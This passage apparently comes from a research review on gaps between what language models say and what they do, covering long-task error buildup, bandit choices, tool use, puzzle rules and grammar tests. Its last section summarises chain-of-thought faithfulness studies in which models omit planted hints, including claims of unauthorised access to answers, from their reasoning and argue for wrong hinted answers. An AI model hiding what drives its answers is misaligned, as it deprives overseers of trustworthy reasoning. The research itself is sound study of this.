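For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, this gives $-0.693 / -0.01005$, or about 69 steps. For $p = 0.999$, it gives about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Steps at which success falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting a model's per-step error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

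The formula also explains part of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the probability of success. The next table shows this probability for a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
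| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this model's accuracy would appear to collapse suddenly, even though its error rate stays the same. One published result fits this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine disks. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, or roughly one success in 25 attempts, so steady small errors would produce a score near zero.

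Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by making R1 always pick its most probable token, and it then failed at eight disks. But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, so the model can still work out a move wrongly. Each number of disks also has only one starting position, so this method gives a single attempt per size.

Their other findings fit a constant error rate less well. If the first mistake typically comes around move 45, a model with a constant error rate would fail more than a third of five-disk puzzles, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. The models apparently made more errors per move on larger puzzles, and the shorter chains of thought may be part of the reason.

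### When errors lead to more errors

To study execution without a puzzle, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. If "chair" were 37 and "bread" were −12, the correct total would be 37 after "chair" and 25 after "bread". Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the task tests only execution.

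They first gave one word per turn to models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required an immediate answer. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. The researchers therefore tested looking up and adding separately, and found that models did much better at each alone than at the two together.

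Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the series went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the accumulation of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the record of earlier turns contained no errors, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself matters. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the record, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but they also got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

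This is good evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes, because the task and the length of the text stayed the same. It also shows that the formula's assumption of independent errors is wrong for these models. A plausible explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the same pattern, and a list full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

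Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. For models without reasoning, deleting older turns from the text also helped, but this works only because the next step requires just the latest total. Asking models to check their earlier work helped Gemma 3 models at first but used up their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checking itself.

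Sinha and colleagues also read notes on agents' failed runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is loose because an agent that keeps repeating an action may be stuck for another reason.

Reasoning had an even larger effect on how much a model could do in one answer. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, no model they tested managed more than six words, as expected from theories about the limits of one forward pass. With it, the best models handled much longer lists. The last column applies the formula to their 2025 scores.

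| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as Claude, but this implies a difference of only about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. The steps are also easier than moves in a puzzle, because a model can add numbers in any order and group them as it likes. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, where order matters. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working, but models that did so again managed much longer chains.

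### Procedures that no model has seen before

The Tower of Hanoi is famous, and adding up a list is the same operation over and over. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, generated new arithmetic procedures instead. Each begins with two inputs, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and every later step combines two earlier values. One example starts from 5 and 8:

$$\begin{aligned}
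S_3 &= S_1 + S_2 = 13\\
S_4 &= S_2 \times S_3 = 104\\
S_5 &= S_4 \div S_2 = 13\\
S_6 &= S_5 - S_2 = 5\\
S_7 &= S_2 \times S_6 = 40
\end{aligned}$$

The model has to return the last value. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models 55,000 such problems of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Models almost never followed a wrong answer with a right one.

This decline is much slower than the formula predicts. An accuracy of 63% on 5 steps implies about 91% per step, which would leave almost no correct answers on 95 steps. The difference is probably because the average mixes very different models and tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 60% of all problems right and Mistral-7B got 1.5%, so nearly all the successes on long procedures must come from the stronger models and the easier operations. An average like this can't be turned into an error rate per step.

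Some failures have little to do with following a procedure. Models scored about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as $10^{190}$, and answers had to match the reference to three decimal places. For decimal inputs, the marking program could reject an exact answer because the reference values came from ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds.

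In the *look-back* experiment, the researchers varied how far back a step could reach for its values, from the most recent one to any of the last seven. Average accuracy fell by about 24 points as this range widened, although the number of steps stayed the same. Models therefore have trouble not only with longer procedures but also with finding the right earlier value when it isn't close by.

Panda and colleagues also emphasise that models often gave no usable answer. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable final answer fell by about 25 points on average, while accuracy fell by 43. The study does not report what share of failures were missing or premature answers. But even if every newly missing answer would have been correct, missing answers would explain only about 25 of the 43 points, and wrong answers must explain the rest.

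Unreadable answers could explain much more of the accuracy loss in some models than in others. Accuracy fell by more than 55 points for Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-4B, but their share of readable answers fell by only 12, 13 and 4 points, so most of the loss came from wrong answers. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of readable answers fell by 61 points, which could account for its whole decline in accuracy.

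Premature answers are harder to interpret. As procedures got longer, models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained, which the researchers call under-execution. But gpt-oss-120b often answered immediately with no visible steps, and it had the highest accuracy. The prompt also gave contradictory instructions, telling models to show every intermediate step and then to output only the final answer. A model that left out steps was following the second instruction, so a missing step isn't good evidence that the model failed to carry it out.

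### Accumulated slips or a real dissociation

Any system that sometimes makes mistakes will eventually show a gap between description and execution if the task keeps getting longer. The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi is equally correct for 3 disks and for 30, but the chance of carrying it out perfectly shrinks with every disk. A person who had to dictate 255 moves without seeing the pegs would probably make a mistake too, but that wouldn't mean they didn't understand the puzzle. None of these studies tested people, so they can't show whether models fail earlier than people would.

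On the simplest reading, models know the method, nearly always apply it correctly, and fail because small errors add up. Such failures would be due to chance, so they would not be a dissociation as defined earlier. Under the formula, tiny error rates are enough to produce large collapses, and the results for R1 at eight and nine disks are consistent with this.

But errors become more frequent after earlier errors, on larger puzzles, and when a step depends on a value from further back, so their rate isn't constant. Counting tests show the sharpest contrast with a gradual buildup of errors. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, how many times a letter appeared in a list such as "a, a, a, a". They lengthened the list until each model failed.

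The models counted exactly up to some length, then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. If they had been adding one for each letter and occasionally slipping, their answers would have drifted from the true count gradually. The length at which the jump happened differed between models, and for some it changed when the researchers used another letter or separator. This is hard to explain if the models were following a general rule for counting. They seem instead to have a limited capacity to keep track, which works perfectly until it runs out.

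The reasoning versions of these models used several times as many tokens but gained little, and some did worse. This seems to conflict with the huge benefit of reasoning in the running-sum task. One likely difference is that with a list of distinct words, a model can copy out each word with its number and see which comes next, whereas in a row of identical letters it can easily lose its place.

In another test, GPT-5.4-mini had to count and solve a separate problem from the same prompt. Reasoning and coding problems caused more counting errors than irrelevant text of the same length did. Dai and Fan conclude that counting and problem-solving compete for the same limited resource, and that models don't reliably follow even simple rules. The evidence for the first conclusion comes from a single small model. The second is fair for counting from memory, but a long row of identical letters is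 an unusually hard case, and most real procedures leave some written record of progress.

These experiments are evidence of a limited gap between describing a task and doing it. Models that had the right method, and could usually apply it for a while, failed because they lost track of the current state or built on earlier mistakes. These failures are more systematic than random error, but they also differ from failing to apply a known rule to an easy case, as when a model knows the lengths of two rivers and picks the shorter one as longer. A correct description of a method, or even a correct start, is therefore weak evidence of how long a model can keep following it.

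### Running code instead

If a model can write a correct program but can't carry it out, the obvious remedy is to have a computer run it. This solves the problem completely for the Tower of Hanoi, because a computer still executes the steps correctly after 40 moves.

Srivastava and colleagues measured the benefit on their hardest set of tasks, which includes the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic puzzles.

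| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy when it can run code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.4% |

The weakest model gained the most, 26 points. That would make sense if small models can often set up a problem that they can't work through by hand. But the gains don't measure execution alone, because a program can also search through thousands of possibilities and find a solution that the model had no method for.

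Using tools also takes skill. GPT-5 used them successfully 94.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model. Even GPT-5 failed about a third of the hard tasks when it could run code. A computer will run a program even if its method is wrong, so the model has to describe the method exactly. When a problem is unfamiliar, describing the method is often harder than carrying it out, as it was with the new grid puzzles.

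Some procedures also can't be turned into a program. A model that sorts 500 complaint letters by seriousness has to judge each letter itself, and it can drift or lose its place just as it can in a long sum. A program can keep the list and the running totals, and can present one letter at a time so that the model doesn't see its earlier mistakes, but it can't make the individual judgements more accurate.

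Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the students understand. Excluding tools is reasonable for testing what the model can do on its own. Someone deciding whether to give a job to an agent needs to test the model with the tools it will have in use, on a task as long as the real one.

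## Decision experiments: the reasoning is right and the choice is wrong

Decision experiments record both a model's reasoning and its choice to look for what researchers call a *knowing-doing gap*, where the model states the right answer or method and then acts otherwise. A model that fails at move 45 of a long puzzle may simply have slipped, but that explanation is less convincing when a model works out in writing which option is best and then immediately picks another.

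### Ten buttons with unknown payoffs

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. For example, the player might have 50 presses to earn as much as possible from ten buttons. Each press pays a random amount, and the average differs from button to button. Pressing the best button found so far is the safe choice, but an untried button may pay more.

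The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule handles this trade-off by giving every button a score and always pressing the one with the highest. At press $t$, the score of button $a$ is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average payoff so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with each press of that button. An untried button has $n_a = 0$ and so an infinite score, which means that the rule tries every button once before it relies on the averages.

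In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write down the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. In the example they print, Gemma had pressed only the blue and green buttons. The next table compares Gemma's scores with the correct scores for $t = 11$, the value Gemma used.

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Correct score | Gemma's score |
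|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Each of the others | 0 | none | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Gemma's arithmetic was poor, but it put the buttons in the right order and gave the untried ones an infinite score. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green.

Gemma played 64 games of 50 presses, or 3,200 decisions. A program checked Gemma's calculations and found that they identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. In those cases, Gemma pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% it made the *greedy* choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction instead gives 64% for greedy choices. The 58% and 21% may also be shares of all decisions, in which case they are 67% and 24% of the correctly calculated ones. On any of these readings,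 Gemma chose wrongly after more than three-quarters of its correct calculations.

These errors mostly repeat one mistake. A greedy choice counts as an error only while some button is untried, because once all have been tried, the best button overall is also the best of those tried. A player who never tries the last three buttons therefore makes the same error on every press until the game ends. The calculation is also easiest while a button is untried, since that button's score is infinite whatever the other numbers are.

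Other games, in which the models could choose freely, also suggest that Gemma's main problem was that it explored too little. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried only about 65% of the buttons. When it had to try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB rule.

With 20 buttons, Gemma's greedy choices lost less over 50 presses than the UCB rule did, because the rule used 20 presses to try every button. So "optimal" here means following the rule, which isn't always the best way to play a short game. Gemma's greedy choices were still failures of execution, because its instructions were to follow the rule.

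### Rewarding better choices

Schmied and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on two smaller versions of Gemma, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote their own reasoning and pressed a button, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs. Both models lost less money afterwards. The share of buttons the smaller model tried also rose by about 12 percentage points, and a bonus for each new button raised that share from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised the smaller model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75.

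The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained only the smaller ones. The trained models may have picked up a habit of trying new buttons without paying any closer attention to their own calculations. Such a habit can be enough to play well, since in another experiment a model that learned only from a UCB player's button presses, with no calculations, did about as well as UCB itself.

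Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, applied a similar remedy to small agents that answer questions about scientific papers. These agents sometimes worked out that an answer was probably in another part of a paper, then repeated the same failed search. Wang and colleagues had the agents draft a plan first and rewarded the plan and the answer separately. A score combining accuracy with the number of steps rose by 5.5% for their 3-billion-parameter model and 3.2% for their 7-billion-parameter model. But the reward for a plan depended on how confidently the agent wrote it and whether the final answer was right, not on whether the agent followed the plan.

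### Rotten food in NetHack

Before the bandit study, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap when it tested models on six games, ranging from simple navigation on a grid to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly said that rotten food was very dangerous when the researchers asked. Even the best model at NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 1.5% progress.

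GPT-4o's deaths from eating rotten food may not be cases of knowing and not doing. It may have known that rotten food kills without realising that this food was rotten. NetHack doesn't display the age of a corpse, so a player has to remember when the monster died, and the agents could see only their last 16 observations.

### Misreading the situation or mishandling it

*STOCKTAKE*, a test by Deb and Krishnan (2026), tries to separate these two kinds of failure. An agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors change during that time: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. The agent sees only indirect signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Every week it must write down what it thinks is happening and place an order. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks,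 flying it in costs $15, and each sale missed for lack of stock costs $20.

One could compare the agent's costs with those of an ideal player who knows the hidden conditions. But then nobody could tell whether the agent lost money because it didn't know something or because it knew and didn't act. Deb and Krishnan's reference player therefore sees only the signs that the agent sees. Each week it updates the probability of every hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest of a few actions. The skill score compares the agent with this player and with a simple rule that ignores the signs and tops up stock to a fixed level:

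$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{cost of simple rule} - \text{cost of agent}}{\text{cost of simple rule} - \text{cost of reference player}}$$

In one game, costs were $9,101 for the simple rule, which ignores the signs, $6,932 for the reference player and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the agent did worse than the rule.

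| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named nearly all the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but some models ran up much higher costs than others. In one game, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on their way and customers were buying about 20 a week. It was still paying for the excess long after the canal reopened. Claude made the opposite mistake in another game. It recognised that the port was congested, but it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as stock on the way, so it stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty.

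Deb and Krishnan point out that the last column is a poor measure of the gap. It doesn't count overspending like DeepSeek's. It also rises with the severity of the problem, because serious problems are easier to notice and harder to manage. Every model ran short more often in the bad weeks it had diagnosed than in those it had missed.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents failed mainly at acting rather than at reading the situation. The contrast between the first two columns supports this less strongly than it seems to. A language model graded the agents' notes and counted a problem as noticed if the agent named it. The grading did not penalize false alarms, so an agent that listed all six problems every week would have scored 100%.

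Naming port congestion is also much easier than deciding how much to order during it. The reference player knew the exact probability that each problem would begin or end, whereas the agents had only a description in words. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from missing information and some from the difficulty of planning, and neither would be a dissociation. The negative scores are harder to explain this way, because an agent could have scored 0 by following the simple rule, which needs no forecast.

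### Mentioning the right treatment

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most from treatment guidelines and the rest from published cases of colorectal cancer. A rule-based program checked whether each final decision matched the reference answer and whether the reasoning mentioned the correct next step. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct step but the final decision did not.

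Those percentages are shares of all items, including the many where the model never mentioned the right step, which makes them look small next to Gemma's. The error rate is higher when only the items where the model mentioned the right step are counted. If every correct decision also had the right step in its reasoning, Qwen 3.6-Plus, which had the largest gap, would have failed to choose that step in roughly 23% of those items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the smallest, in roughly 16%.

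It is doubtful whether the models could identify the right treatment in all these cases. Typically, the model listed it along with one or two others and then requested more information, or presented several treatments without choosing one. Including the right treatment in a list doesn't show that the model could tell which one was right.

Caution was also usually correct in this test, since about 84% of the guideline items required more information before any action. Gemini's gap was small partly because it committed more readily, often to the wrong choice. It acted too early on 20.9% of guideline items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models.

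### Needing a tool and not calling it

An agent also has to decide when to use a tool and when to answer without one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defined the need for a tool separately for each model. Four small models answered every question ten times without tools, and a model counted as needing a tool for a question if it got any of the ten answers wrong. The models could then use a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. They either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

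Some of these mismatches are harmless. Qwen3-8B used the calculator without needing it on 38.2% of arithmetic problems, which accounts for nearly all its mismatches there. Llama-3.2-3B made the more serious mistake of not using the calculator when it needed it, on 39.0% of the problems.

To find out whether the models had detected the need for the tool, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. In most of the mismatches they traced in two models, the model made the wrong choice even though the probe gave the right answer. When they used the probe to decide whether to call the tool, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 42% to 9%. Its activations therefore contained useful information about when it needed help that its decisions didn't use well.

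But the models did not *say* that they needed help. When Cheng and colleagues asked them to answer yes or no before starting, Llama-3.1-8B said no to every factual question, and the other answers matched the models' real needs only weakly at best. The models then mostly did as they had said, departing from their own answers on only 2% to 20% of the arithmetic problems. So these models usually described their needs poorly in words and acted on that description, which is quite different from knowing what to do and not doing it.

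The benchmark *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores a model's judgement of whether it needs a tool separately from its use of the tool. It then subtracts the share of cases where only the action was right from the share where only the judgement was right. On tasks that all required a tool, this difference was 42.58 percentage points for an ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. As with the river lengths, writing out the reasoning seems to help a model use what it knows. The reasoning version may still have had many mismatches, though, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. And since every task required a tool, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on judgement.

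### Professed values

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, also report a "knowledge-action gap", but theirs is between the values that models profess and the values their choices express. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence, security and power. The models also answered the 15,000 questions in the ValAct-15k dataset, which is based on 3,000 dilemmas posted on Reddit. Each question offers four actions that express different values. The correlation between professed and chosen values averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did a shorter version.

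Under the UCB rule, only one button is correct, but a model that values benevolence could give various kinds of advice about a custody dispute. If it rates benevolence highly and then recommends the cautious option, it has not necessarily made a mistake. The low correlation is a good reason not to predict a model's advice from a questionnaire, but it isn't evidence that the model knew the right answer and failed to give it.

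A second experiment in the study does have right answers. Four models averaged 88.7% accuracy when asked to pick the action that best expressed a given value. When asked to answer as a person who holds that value, their accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percentage points. This comparison is closer to a paired test, and the gap is small.

### Who decides that the reasoning was correct

To show that a choice went against correct reasoning, researchers first need a way to judge the reasoning. In the bandit study, a program compared the top-scoring buttons. In *STOCKTAKE*, a language model looked for the names of problems. A second model agreed with it on the exact list in only 43% of sampled weeks, but in 89% when only real problems counted. In the cancer study, oncologists agreed with 93.1% of a program's verdicts, but they checked the decisions, not whether the reasoning contained the right step.

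All these judges give credit for getting one ingredient of a good decision right, even if the rest of the reasoning is wrong. Gemma's printed answer counted as correct because it gave the untried buttons infinite scores. But in the same answer, Gemma wrongly stated that green had the highest score, and then pressed green. A judge who read the whole answer would have marked the reasoning wrong and found no conflict between it and the choice.

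*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes the same pattern in other agents, which carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds evidence that the written reasoning influences the choice. The researchers gave agents in a simple grid world the beginning of the reasoning from another decision and forced them to act, and the agents' actions followed the inserted text.

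Decision experiments show that a model can write down the information it needs and still choose badly, so an accurate analysis is not enough reason to approve the action that follows it. They rarely show that a model acted against its own conclusion. To test for this, researchers would have to grade the analysis, the stated conclusion and the action separately.

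## Right answers with a wrong or missing account

A model can also get a task right and explain it badly. Its account may describe a method that misses the point of the task, or it may leave out a factor that determined the answer.

### Right grids with unintended rules

The puzzles at the start of this reference come from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Beger and colleagues gave them to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with one number per colour. o3 got 77.1% of the grids right with medium reasoning effort and no tools. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0% right.

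The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fitted the worked examples but missed that idea, and an *incorrect* rule did not fit the examples. The published percentages convert to the following counts for o3.

| o3's stated rule | Grid right | Grid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 253 | 9 |
| Unintended | 83 | 53 |
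| Incorrect | 34 | 47 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 370 | 110 |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 117 (32%) of its 370 correct grids. For people the share was about 9%, but that leaves out the 19% of their correct grids where the rule was missing or too unclear to grade. Classifying rules also takes judgement. When four researchers independently graded the same sample, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules.

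Some unintended rules relied on the colour numbers, which were arbitrary labels. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 chose a colour because it had the largest number. Other rules used a stand-in for the intended concept. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This worked because the shapes on top hid part of the bottom one, but it would fail if a shape higher up had large gaps.

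A model that states an unintended rule can still be accurately describing what it did, since over 90% of the grids examined matched the stated rule. The wrong grids are stronger evidence of this than the right ones, which would fit any adequate rule. A wrong grid that follows from an odd rule is hard to explain unless the model used that rule or something close to it.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the number-based rules reflect a real habit. When the researchers replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%. But symbols may simply be harder to read as a grid, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had been doing arithmetic on colours.

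The 34 right grids with incorrect rules are better candidates for a false account, because those rules failed on the examples they were meant to explain. But a model could also follow a faulty rule and get the right grid by luck. The rule a model states can also change between attempts. When o3 attempted a sample of the puzzles three times, it gave the same class of rule every time on only 54% of them.

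### Right rules with wrong grids

When o3 was given the same ConceptARC puzzles as images, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 27 correct grids. It still gave the intended rule for 146 puzzles, but it got the grid wrong for 131 of those (90%). In text, it got the grid wrong for only 9 of the 262 puzzles for which it gave the intended rule (3%), but it also often solved puzzles without finding that rule.

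With images, the models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place, or confused colours, so most of these failures probably have little to do with applying a rule. Even when o3 could use image-processing code, 49% of its answers contained such errors, as did 77% of Gemini's. With code, o3's accuracy rose to 29.2%, but it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles.

The results also don't show a double dissociation, defined earlier as a change that raises one score and lowers the other. Moving from text to images lowered both of o3's scores, so both could depend on how well it reads the grid.

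The comparison with people has a similar weakness, since people saw images and the models saw numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also use number-based shortcuts if they worked from text. They reply that they are questioning whether a high score implies humanlike reasoning, and o3's own rules are enough for that.

### Grammar that models use but misjudge

Researchers can use grammar to test a language model for skill without explanation, because the model constantly has to predict grammatical text. As in Hu and Frank's study, described earlier, they can check whether the model gives a higher probability to "the points system acts as a guide" than to "the points system act as a guide", or they can ask it which sentence is correct.

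The two methods often disagree. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) traces the debate to 2023, when one group found that models judged grammar little better than chance when asked and tended to answer "yes". Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy replied the same year that such failures need not mean the models lack the grammar. To answer a question about a sentence, a model must also understand and follow the question.

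Chen and Jumelet compared the two methods on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word ending, which makes one of them ungrammatical. In the direct test, a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In the asked test, it sees both sentences and must answer "1" or "2". Guessing would score 50% on either test. The next table shows results for the largest chat model from each of six families, with every language weighted equally.

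| Model | Direct | Asked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

Among Gemma 3 models, the gap shrinks with size in the seven languages with the most text on the web, from 22.8 points for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 3.8 points for the largest (27 billion). In the languages with the least text, the gap stays at about 4 points, but only because the models also do badly on the direct test, so there is little knowledge for the asked test to miss.

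Gemma 4 reverses the pattern, apparently because its direct score is worse, not because it is unusually good at answering questions. Before chat training, it scored 85.6% on the direct test and 84.4% when asked. Chat training lowered the first score by 9.5 points and the second by only 2. Chat models also had to score the sentences in a conversation format, where an isolated sentence may be unexpected whether or not it is grammatical. The direct test is therefore not a pure measure of a model's knowledge either.

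The gap is between preferring the right sentence and reporting which one is right. Neither test requires the model to state the rule of grammar, so the results don't show a gap between using a rule and stating it. The shrinking gap supports Hu and Levy's explanation, since larger models are generally better at following instructions. The study covers only agreement, such as "acts" with "system". Chen and Jumelet also turned reasoning off, so models that reason before answering might show an even smaller gap.

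### Planting a cause and looking for it in the account

Omissions in a model's account are hard to detect when nobody knows what caused the answer, so researchers can plant a cause themselves. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They checked that the hint affected the answer, then looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought.

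Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included claims that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on hard mathematics and programming, expecting that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would mention more of what influenced it. The model did mention more at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time,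 and often argued instead that the wrong answer was right.

Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. A model that needs to write out its steps might be less likely to leave out the one its answer depended on.

### Why two studies disagree about the same model

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint given in words. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had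 little relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Anthropic reported. Young offers three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Anthropic's version of the unauthorised-access hint, for example, left it up to the model whether to use the information, but Young's included an instruction to use it. A model that has just received an instruction is more likely to discuss it.

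The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. Young graded the same transcripts with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave R1 a rate of 94.8%, a 20-point difference from the first method. The next table shows the results of both methods for all 12 models together.

| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
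|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
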